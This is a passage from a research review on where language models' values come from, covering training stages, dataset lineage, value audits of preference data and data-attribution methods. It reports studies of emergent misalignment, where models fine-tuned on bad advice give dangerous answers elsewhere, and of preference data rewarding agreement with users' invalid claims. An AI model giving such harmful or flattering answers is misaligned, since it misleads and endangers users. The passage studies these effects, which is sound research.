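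For a retrieval pipeline, this suggests correcting a known slant during SFT, before any DPO or GRPO. Balanced preference pairs added afterwards would probably leave most of the slant in place. But repeating SFT amplifies any imbalance that remains in the new data.

### Evidence from full training pipelines

SFT also seems to matter a great deal in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned pre-trained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly in tests of moral dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a programming task, and responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

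Despite the title, the experiment can't separate the effects of pre-training and SFT, because the published comparison doesn't include the models before SFT, as commenters on the Google DeepMind post noted. One commenter also suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. The researchers caution against applying the result to other model families and say that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They plan to intervene more at the SFT stage, although Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that simply filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

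DPO had a larger effect on the values of the open model OLMo 3 7B. *Where do LLM values come from* describes a test with 43,960 queries, each posing an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "luxury" or "trauma responsiveness". A model judge scored how far each answer favoured either value, and the researchers ranked OLMo's values after every training stage. The rankings changed most during one of the SFT stages and during DPO, and very little during reinforcement learning. Values related to safety rose during SFT, then fell during DPO, even though the developers had curated the DPO data.

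This can be reconciled with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that standard preference data changes little, because the two studies measure different things. Chosen and rejected answers could take the same stance on immigration and still differ in how readily they comply with a risky request. Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper from the same project. Their predictions used the difference between how the model represents the chosen and rejected answers, and had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. That supports the idea that DPO teaches whatever distinguishes the two answers, including contrasts the developers didn't intend.

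The OLMo researchers also found that training on only the safer half of WildChat during SFT increased the model's preference for safety more than training on all of it, because the other half weakened that preference. As in Liu and colleagues' mixtures, the balance of the data mattered, and adding more examples did not necessarily strengthen the effect.

### How far stances represent values

Most of the controlled experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the Gemini study measured safety rather than opinions. Larger models have more knowledge from pre-training and might respond differently to a few thousand opinionated examples.

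Liu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions are also somewhat unlike ordinary use. Their models tend to choose certain option numbers, which affects the results, and ordinary instruction-tuned models have a similar weakness. Three of these instruction-tuned models changed about half their answers, on average, between the reversed order and other versions of the prompt. The group labels are also crude, because the two parties' full ranges of answers were similar on many questions. On such a question, a model could switch sides without moving very far from either group's views.

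Fine-tuning can change a model's stance on a topic even when the data expresses no view on it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on opinions about sports teams also changed their political answers, in no clear partisan direction. The original models usually denied having personal beliefs, while every training example expressed a definite preference. The fine-tuned models may have learned to state opinions, or they may have become less coherent. Similarly, blunt forum answers about family loans could make a model more outspoken about immigration, even if none of the answers mentioned it.

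Refusals also make values harder to measure. *Where do LLM values come from* found that many leading models' value rankings correlated strongly with how often they refuse requests in general. If a corpus change makes a model refuse more, many of its measured values may shift at once. This could look like a broad change in outlook even if the model has only learned to refuse more often.

A model's actions can also differ from its stated views. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested models on 586 scenarios in which they had to act, at successive stages of training. The lean towards the option counted as a violation grew from 0.021 after SFT to 0.033 after DPO and 0.039 after reinforcement learning. The changes are small, but a developer who measured only stated views could miss them. A model trained on the blogger's story about the failing shop might answer that families should help each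 other without conditions, then draft a repayment contract when a user asks for help with a loan.

None of these experiments used a generator to write training answers from retrieved text. Liu and colleagues' data had 25 rewordings of each question and only two competing answers, so the majority answer was easy to learn. Retrieved documents about family loans would describe different brothers, debts and reasons, and many would recommend something between a gift and a refusal. A model trained on examples made from them might learn when each kind of advice applies, and amplify the majority view less than models did on the survey questions. Or it might ignore those details and learn only the most common advice.

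## Auditing where examples came from and what values they hold

In the invented example of the failing shop, the generator turned a blogger's case against written terms into advice to use them. To trace that change to the generator, an auditor needs both a record of the text's origin, or data lineage, and a measurement of the values it expresses. With only the record, the auditor would expect the text to express the blogger's view, and with only the measurement, they could not tell whether the advice came from the blogger or the generator. Researchers have mostly developed the two methods separately.

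### What a record of origin needs

A record can help trace values only if it covers individual training examples. It begins with the source page's address, the date the author wrote the page and the date a crawler copied it. Pages change or disappear, so an address without a date may lead to different text. The licence affects who can check the example, because a developer who isn't allowed to republish a page can give outsiders only its address.

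The record for each example should include the retrieval query and the seed example behind it, which show why the pipeline picked the source page out of millions. It should also include the filter's name, score and cut-off, which show why the filter kept the page. A list of rejected pages is useful too, because auditors need it to check whether the filter kept one view's pages at a higher rate than another's. The record should also include the generator's name and version, and the prompt, because "Rewrite this as balanced advice" and "Rewrite this in the author's voice" could produce opposite recommendations from the same blog post.

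All of this information exists while the pipeline is running, so developers only have to save it. At a kilobyte per example, the records for a million examples would take up about a gigabyte.

### Tracing datasets through their documentation

Outside auditors usually have to work from what developers publish. Large audits of this kind began with the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts who traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 70 per cent and error rates above 50 per cent. A licence is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so these sites are unlikely to be more reliable about retrieval queries or filters.

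Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language models to automate a related task, which is to work out which datasets went into which others. Their system handles each dataset in four steps:

1. One model reads the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and lists the papers, code repositories and blog posts that it links to.
2. Other models fetch those documents and remove irrelevant parts.
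3. A third group looks for datasets that the developers actually used, leaving out any they mention only as benchmarks or comparisons. For each source, these models record its name, how the developers used it, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence.
4. A final model merges duplicates, matches informal names to entries on Hugging Face, and deletes any link whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it.

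The system then repeats the same steps for each source until it reaches datasets that have no known source or were released before 2020. People review the low-confidence links. Starting from 83 popular datasets, the team built a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

They do not report how many links are correct, and some details are doubtful. For instance, the published results date FineWeb to September 2021, although Hugging Face released it in 2024. That error could cause the fourth step to delete real links to FineWeb's more recent sources. Vague documentation can also cause errors. If developers write only that their data is "based on" another dataset, the system may record that they included it directly. This could seriously mislead an audit of values, because a copied answer keeps its author's judgements, while a rewritten one may not.

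The graph nevertheless shows considerable reuse. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 links, so many of them derive from datasets that were themselves derived from others. General-purpose datasets had an average depth of only 1.05, but their values aren't necessarily easier to trace, because the system could find no further source for 68 per cent of them. Some of those are original, and others may just be poorly documented.

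Reuse can also give a source more weight than anyone intended. The open-instruct-v1 dataset includes Self-Instruct's data twice, once directly and once through Alpaca. In SFT, an example that appears twice counts twice, so the 175 seed tasks behind Self-Instruct gain influence by accident. Li and colleagues found 46 per cent redundancy in open-instruct-v1, though only 17 of the 83 datasets exceeded 1 per cent. They counted only exact copies, so their test would miss any example that a model had reworded.

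Text can pass through several datasets by these links. Of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a test of university-level science and mathematics, 564 appeared word for word in the Open-Platypus dataset. OpenHermes-2.5, which draws on Open-Platypus, also contained 498 of them, and a third dataset that draws on OpenHermes contained 371. The makers of the third dataset may never have looked at TheoremQA. UltraFeedback, one of the preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, contains 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. A developer who trains on UltraFeedback and then tests on TruthfulQA is therefore partly testing how the model handles questions it has already seen.

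The system cannot find a source that developers left out of their documentation. It also links whole datasets, not individual examples, so for data made with CRAFT, its graph could show a link to C4 but not which C4 documents the retriever picked.

The same laboratory in Shanghai runs a platform that combines a lineage explorer with training experiments. For *OpenDataArena* (OpenDataArena Team, 2025), the team fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on more than 120 datasets in over 600 training runs, keeping the training settings fixed for each base model so that only the dataset varied. This is close to the experiment that research on values lacks, but the team judges a dataset by "its ability to concretely improve a model's capabilities", and the 22 benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning. Asking the same models questions about immigration or family duty would add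 little to the cost. The lineage explorer could then help identify datasets that share a generator but differ in their sources.

### What the EU's public summaries would reveal

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that place new general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training content. They have to follow a template from the European Commission, which asks for:

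- the names of the main public datasets
- a general description of private datasets
- for pages the company scraped itself, the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- whether the company used its customers' data
- whether it used synthetic data, and which models generated it
- how it dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

A summary of this kind could name a retrieval corpus without identifying it as one. If a company used a pipeline like CRAFT, the summary might list C4 among the public datasets and the generator under synthetic data without connecting the two. It is also unclear whether retrieved documents count as training content when the model trains only on rewritten versions of them. A company that decided they do not might name only the generator.

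The list of domains would show the large forums and news sites in a corpus. The site of the blogger with the failing shop, like most other personal sites, would almost certainly be among the 90 per cent of domains that the company doesn't have to name. The template also has no field for retrieval queries, filter scores or value content. It may help a publisher find out whether a company used its articles, but it would tell an auditor of values little beyond where to start asking questions.

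### Sorting preference data into seven values

The other kind of audit starts from the text itself. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) set out to measure which human values appear in the data developers use for preference training. To build a list of values, they searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value", collected 2,361 items, and kept 120 articles they considered relevant to AI. They gave each article one dominant value, then grouped these values into seven categories: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice and rights.

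Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. Before starting, they all labelled the same 200 conversations and reached an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The team used the labels to train a classifier from RoBERTa, a small language model, and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. These were Alpaca GPT-4, which consists of GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, and WebGPT Comparisons, which contains answers that an OpenAI model wrote after searching the web.

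The table gives the percentage of examples in three of the seven categories. The first column is based on the researchers' labels and the others on the classifier's.

| Category | HH-RLHF, labelled by hand | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | Alpaca GPT-4 | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96 | 31.71 | 31.82 | 26.45 | 5.67 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75 | 33.84 | 33.71 | 66.56 | 78.17 |
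| Justice and rights | 3.12 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour useful information over social and civic values, and they worry that models trained on them will handle questions of justice poorly. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the categories mostly describe what a conversation is about. One user asked how to buy a slave, and the assistant replied, "Are you sure you want to do that?" The researchers counted this under justice and rights. They labelled an answer that mocked women as civility and tolerance, though they noted that it was harmful. A dataset could therefore score highly on justice while its answers consistently opposed it. The four invented answers about the brother's rent all respond to the same question, so they might well get the same label.

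The figures for chosen and rejected answers are nearly identical, which fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that such pairs rarely differ in values. But the method itself makes a match likely. In HH-RLHF, the two versions of a conversation are the same until the assistant's last reply, and the classifier processes at most 128 tokens. If the software cuts off the end of a long conversation, as such software does by default, the classifier never processes the part that differs.

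### Finding preferences without a list

A list made in advance can't include a value that its makers didn't think of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from the data instead. For each pair of answers, they subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using only a few of its features (about four of 32, with their settings).

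At this point a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, a language model reads five pairs with high values and describes what sets the two answers apart, such as "uses emojis". Another model then applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the team drops the feature if the results don't match its values. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

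Here *z<sub>j</sub>* is how much more answer A shows feature *j* than answer B does, and *ℓ* is the difference in their lengths. As in the DPO loss, *σ* keeps the result between 0 and 1. The team fits the numbers *α*, *β<sub>j</sub>* and *γ* to the data. If *β<sub>j</sub>* is positive, people tended to choose the answer with more of feature *j*, after allowing for length.

The team applied this to seven datasets, including SHP, HH-RLHF, LMArena and Community Alignment. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a site where users vote between two models' answers. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers that a model had written to reflect diverse values. The table lists some of the features and the change in an answer's win rate associated with each.

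| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18 |
| SHP | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12 |
| SHP | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 | 11 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9 |
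| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13 |

The SHP rows confirm some of what the dataset's design suggests, including that Reddit voters reward jokes and personal stories, while the rating prompt in instruction backtranslation lowers the score for personal experience. Two developers could therefore start with the same forum and teach their models opposite lessons about first-hand advice, if one selected answers by votes and the other filtered them with that prompt.

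With about four active features per pair, the method achieved 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. In a sample of 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, 60 per cent of the annotators' explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen features.

The team also tested whether a feature could locate harmful examples. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on safety questions was 46.2 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent without the reversal and 25 per cent for random guessing.

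A feature's name can still suggest the wrong reason for a choice. For the last row of the table, the team's reading of the examples suggests that people disliked sustainability advice when it had little to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a model trained on these choices might learn to avoid sustainability even when it is relevant.

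Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences people expressed from those a dataset could have measured. If both answers always take a secular view of marriage, for example, choosing between them can't reveal a preference for a religious view. Annotators for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, received the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to vary the values, and they differed more in substance. In a bootstrapped dataset, the generator likewise limits which views people or models can choose between.

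### Forty preset traits

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, return to a list, this time of 40 traits that earlier research and online discussions had identified in AI models. The traits cover format, tone, flattery, safety and reasoning. For each pair of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which one shows a trait more, or that both or neither do. The team then compares these decisions with people's choices:

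$$\text{strength}=\kappa\times\text{relevance},\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-0.5}{0.5}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. Within those pairs, *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share in which people chose the answer that shows the trait more. If one answer has more formatting in 40 per cent of pairs, and people choose it in 70 per cent of those pairs, then *κ* is 0.4 and the strength is 0.16.

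That is close to the highest figure the team found in a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10, while refusing to answer scored −0.05. In PRISM, people preferred more polite and less casual answers.

Multiplying by relevance makes sense for finding the traits that affect a dataset most widely, but it hides rare ones. If a question of family duty divided the answers in only 2 per cent of pairs, and people chose the same side 95 per cent of the time, the strength would be just 0.018. Refusals on Chatbot Arena are a real example. Refusal had the largest effect of any feature in Movva and colleagues' analysis, including formatting, while Findeis and colleagues rank it well below formatting. The two teams used different samples, but much of the difference probably comes from whether the measure accounts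 for how often a trait occurs.

### Fixed labels and discovered features

An auditor can apply fixed labels to any dataset and compare the results. Features from a sparse autoencoder are specific to the dataset that produced them, so when Movva and colleagues wanted to compare datasets, they had to turn 12 of the discovered features into fixed labels by writing them down as descriptions and having a model apply them to every dataset. That is probably the best order for auditing a new corpus too, since discovering features first can turn up something unexpected, and turning them into labels then makes the results comparable.

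Discovery also misses differences that the embeddings don't represent. For example, it might have no feature that separates two answers that give opposite advice about a family loan in nearly the same words. Movva and colleagues' method also requires pairs, which SFT data lacks. No known study has tried it, but a developer could pair each retrieved document with its rewritten version, which might show what the generator habitually adds or removes.

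A third approach is to ask a language model why someone might choose each option. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, condensed such reasons into 10 or 15 named scales, depending on the subject. For moral dilemmas, one scale runs from "public" to "private". The scales captured about 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6 per cent for answers from language models, so they leave out most of the ways in which two answers can differ. They can still be useful, because much of what they leave out may have nothing to do with anyone's preferences. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, a model restricted to the scales predicted people's choices better than one restricted to the same number of random directions.

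Categories can also be too broad. "Agrees with the user" can include both flattery and cases where the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model judge whether each claim was valid before rating how far the answer agreed with it. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

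These averages hide large differences. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Suppose a user calls their brother a thief for not repaying a gift. Chatbot Arena's voters would tend to prefer the answer that agrees, while Community Alignment's annotators would slightly prefer one that objects. An audit that counted only agreement would find that both datasets mildly reward it.

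### Classifier errors and the annotators' own values

Most of these audits rely on a model to label far more text than people could read, and the model's mistakes affect the totals in a predictable way. If a share *p* of a dataset truly belongs to a category, the classifier reports a share of

$$q=p\,s+(1-p)\,f$$

where *s* is the fraction of those examples that it finds and *f* is the fraction of other examples that it wrongly includes. Suppose that *s* is 0.65 and *f* is 0.02. A dataset with a true share of 1 per cent would appear to have 2.6 per cent, and one with 20 per cent would appear to have 14.6. The real difference is twentyfold, but the audit would show less than a sixfold one. Errors of this kind make datasets look more alike than they are.

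*Value Imprint* shows how hard such errors can be to notice. On test examples, its classifier had an F1 score (combining how many examples it finds and how many of its labels are right, with 1 as perfect) of 0.88 for justice and rights. This was the highest of the seven categories, compared with 0.63 for empathy and 0.65 for well-being. But the researchers put 3.12 per cent of their hand-labelled conversations, which they say they drew at random from HH-RLHF, under justice and rights, while the classifier put only 1.76 per cent of the full dataset there. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than half a percentage point, so the classifier probably misses many such conversations despite its good score.

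Errors can also favour one side. Ceron and colleagues' stance classifiers missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. Results can depend on the choice of classifier as well. Findeis and colleagues measured how casually newer models write compared with GPT-4o. For GPT-5.1 Chat, the strength was 0.03 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and 0.63 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Most differences between the judges were much smaller, but this one would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model's tone had changed.

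Human labels are the usual standard for checking a classifier, but people disagree too. In *Feedback Forensics*, two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons for ten traits. When both thought a trait applied, they picked the same answer 88 per cent of the time on average. They agreed much less on whether a trait applied at all, and for politeness their agreement on this was only 0.09, barely better than chance. Deciding that a conversation raises a question of politeness, or of justice, is therefore a judgement made before anyone labels the answer.

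High agreement may only mean that the annotators share an outlook or have discussed the categories together. The five *Value Imprint* annotators came from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, but they all worked at the same American university and had talked through the categories beforehand. The categories came from English-language journals, and the researchers acknowledge that they reflect mainly Western values. Their list omits family loyalty, so the blogger's account might go under empathy, because of its generosity, or under duty. Someone who built the list from religious texts or interviews with shopkeepers might have given family its own category, and the same dataset would then have different "dominant" values.

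### An audit record for one example

Lineage and value measurements are more informative together because comparing them can reveal discrepancies that neither would show alone. Suppose that 30 per cent of a dataset comes from a source in which 60 per cent of the answers favour helping relatives without conditions, and the rest comes from a source in which 20 per cent do. If the developers had copied examples at random, about 32 per cent of the dataset would favour unconditional help. If a classifier finds only 10 per cent, a filter or a generator has probably removed the rest, unless the classifier made different mistakes on the new text.

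A record for a single example can show more precisely where the change happened. The invented record below is for the story of the failing shop. The last column is a rough judgement of how often developers publish each field, since no known survey counts this.

| Field | Entry | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A personal blog, with the page's address | Often only the name of the crawl |
| Dates | Written in March 2019, copied in June 2024 | Rarely |
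| Licence | None stated | Sometimes, and often wrong |
| Query | "Should I lend my brother money?", from a seed written by the developers | Rarely |
| Retrieval result | Sixth of eight documents, similarity 0.71 | Rarely |
| Filter | Quality score 0.64, cut-off 0.60 | The method often, the score rarely |
| Original text | "…you don't send your family an invoice…" | Rarely |
| Generator | Model name and version | Usually the name |
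| Prompt | "Rewrite this as general advice" | Sometimes |
| Finished text | "…Putting the terms in writing protects both sides." | Usually, if the dataset is public |
| Stance of the original | Against written terms (two human readers) | Almost never |
| Stance of the finished text | For written terms (classifier, checked by one reader) | Almost never |

The full record for the advice about family loans shows that the source was already warm, and that the stance changed between the original and the finished text. An auditor with only the usual published fields would learn just that a certain model wrote the advice, starting from a page in a large crawl. If the advice seemed too cautious, the obvious remedy would then be to look for warmer sources.

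The record also contains clues to other problems. The page may have ranked only sixth because the query uses the word "lend", which the blogger never does. The quality score barely passed the cut-off, so similar stories may have been excluded for scoring just below it. The record can't show whether this example affected the trained model, which influence methods are designed to estimate. But if hundreds of records with the same prompt show the same reversal, the developer could change the prompt and rerun the documents before training.

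## Tracing a model's values back to source documents

Suppose a model whose training data includes the rewritten blog post tells users to put family loans in writing. An auditor who asks where that advice came from could be asking which training text resembles the model's answer, which training examples made the model more likely to give it, or which source those examples came from. A legal template might match the answer word for word but have had no effect on the model. Thousands of examples on other subjects might have made the model more cautious in general. And an example that did affect the model might be recorded as coming from the blog even though the generator added the advice.

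### Matching the wording

Shared wording is the quickest thing to search for. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with everything the model trained on. For OLMo 2 32B, that is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length and has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
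2. Keep the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by word overlap (BM25), using the user's prompt and the model's answer as the query.

The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

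Tracing works well for facts and quotations. When OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found pages containing the same words, and a user could open and check them. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

A match is even weaker evidence of where a model got a value. If the model writes "get it in writing", the tool could return the post by the blogger with the failing shop, who used those words only to reject the advice. The blog won't match if the model writes "Putting the terms in writing protects both sides", because the generator replaced the blogger's wording. The tool might instead find the generator's finished example, which the model trained on, or any business page with the same phrase.

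*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured how rewording affects tracing, using computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind another method on a score for how highly the true source ranked, because each renamed variable broke the match. A generator changes much more of the wording when it turns a blog post into general advice.

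### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether an example changed a model is to remove it, retrain and compare. For 50,000 examples, that would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) review in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, estimate the result from a single trained model. The influence of a training example *z* on a behaviour is

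$$I(z)=-\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here *θ̂* is the list of the model's trained weights, and *φ* is a number that measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model recommends written terms. The gradient ∇*φ* shows how that number would change if each weight moved slightly. *L*(*z*, *θ̂*) is the loss on the example *z*, which measures how badly the model predicts it, and its gradient shows how the loss would change with each weight. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights move. Multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse of *H* gives how far the example would move the weights, taking into account the effect of the other examples. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

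The result is the rate at which the behaviour changes as *z* gets more weight in training. Removing one of *n* examples reduces its weight by 1/*n*, so the behaviour should change by about −*I*(*z*)/*n*. Researchers often use the loss on a test answer as *φ*. A positive score then means that the example makes the model worse at producing that answer.

Consider a toy model with one weight, *θ*, which measures from 0 to 1 how strongly it favours helping relatives without conditions. It has ten training examples. Four favour unconditional help (*y* = 1), six recommend written terms (*y* = 0), and the loss on each is (*θ* − *y*)². Training settles on the average, 0.4. The behaviour is *θ* itself, so ∇*φ* is 1, and the curvature *H* is 2. For an example that favours unconditional help, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2, so

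$$I=-1\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-1.2)=0.6$$

Removing that example should therefore lower *θ* by 0.6/10 = 0.06. With so small a model, it is easy to check the estimates by retraining:

| Examples removed | Estimated *θ* | *θ* after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One for unconditional help | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| One for written terms | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All four for unconditional help | 0.16 | 0.00 |

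The estimates are good for single examples but poor for groups, because the formula assumes a tiny change to the data. A source is a group of examples, so the summed scores of everything from one blog or forum could be far from the actual effect of removing that source.

Large models need further approximations. The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of a large neural network. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, so that they can invert it. The matrix is also far too big to store, with about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries for a model with 7 billion weights.

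EK-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with roughly 34 million. LiSSA approaches the answer through repeated small corrections, often thousands. Some researchers leave out the Hessian and just compare gradients.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a related family of methods, which follow an example's effect through the steps of training. They compared each example's score with the effect of leaving it out of one step. For Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rank correlation was only 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the learning rate. Much of the error came from a formula that assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. Correcting this raised the correlation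 to between 0.28 and 0.67. Even for a small model, then, these methods can rank examples quite unreliably.

### Bad advice and its wider effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned only on bad career advice may recommend something dangerous to a person with chest pain. Emergent misalignment is a useful test for attribution because the training examples don't contain the behaviour researchers want to trace.

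In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, and did the same for cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 9. Answers below 3 counted as misaligned. To compute influence, they gave better and worse answers to the same question opposite signs, so that the influence scores would reflect what made answers harmful rather than features all the answers shared, such as being in English.

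They then removed a fifth of the career examples and retrained, using 12 combinations of random starting point and data order for each version. For comparison, they also used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, to choose examples to remove.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
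| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The scores were also informative about the examples in between. When the team trained models on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential produced about 20 points less.

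But the drop from 45 to 40 per cent is small. Training on the remaining four-fifths of the data produced nearly the same behaviour, so a developer who found and deleted the examples that most influenced the misalignment would still have a badly misaligned model.

It isn't clear from the influence scores why some examples matter more. Paulo and colleagues had a model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Some examples may have less effect on everything the model learns. Training on only the least influential fifth also reduced bad advice on the original subject, from about 95 per cent to just under 80.

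The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the other two subjects. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect. Two developers who train different models on the same bootstrapped data could therefore both be right to trace the same value to different documents.

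### Tracing a concept

Scores based on a particular answer tend to pick up its incidental details. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model's violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

The team replaced the particular answer with a concept. They began with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", and measured how far the model's activations point that way:

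$$\phi_v(\theta)=v\cdot a(x;\theta)$$

Here *a*(*x*; *θ*) stands for the activations when the model processes the text *x*, and *v* is the direction for the concept. The rest of the influence calculation is the same. For the revenge answer, the calculation identified training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. An auditor could look for a direction that represents the belief that families should help each other unconditionally, but would need to know in advance which value to trace.

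Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each half sound and half flawed: opinions, medical advice, computer code and mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed some and retrained the model. On all four datasets, Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more predictably than ordinary influence functions did. On the code dataset, training on everything gave a score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small selected subset gave roughly ten times that.

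Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, not counting time spent preparing the Hessian. A shortcut that only measures how far each training example's activations point in the concept's direction took 57 seconds. At those rates, a million examples would take about 13 days with either influence method and 16 hours with the shortcut. But the shortcut sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, presumably because incorrect mathematics doesn't resemble text that expresses evil.

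The shortcut did better on Open Assistant, the collection of human-written conversations that supplied the seeds for instruction backtranslation. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale, but they suggest that such methods can work on ordinary human writing as well as on text designed to be harmful.

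### Disagreement between methods

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) compared 12 attribution methods and found that they often disagree. The methods use gradients, the model's own activations, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and applied every method to 1,000 documents per model.

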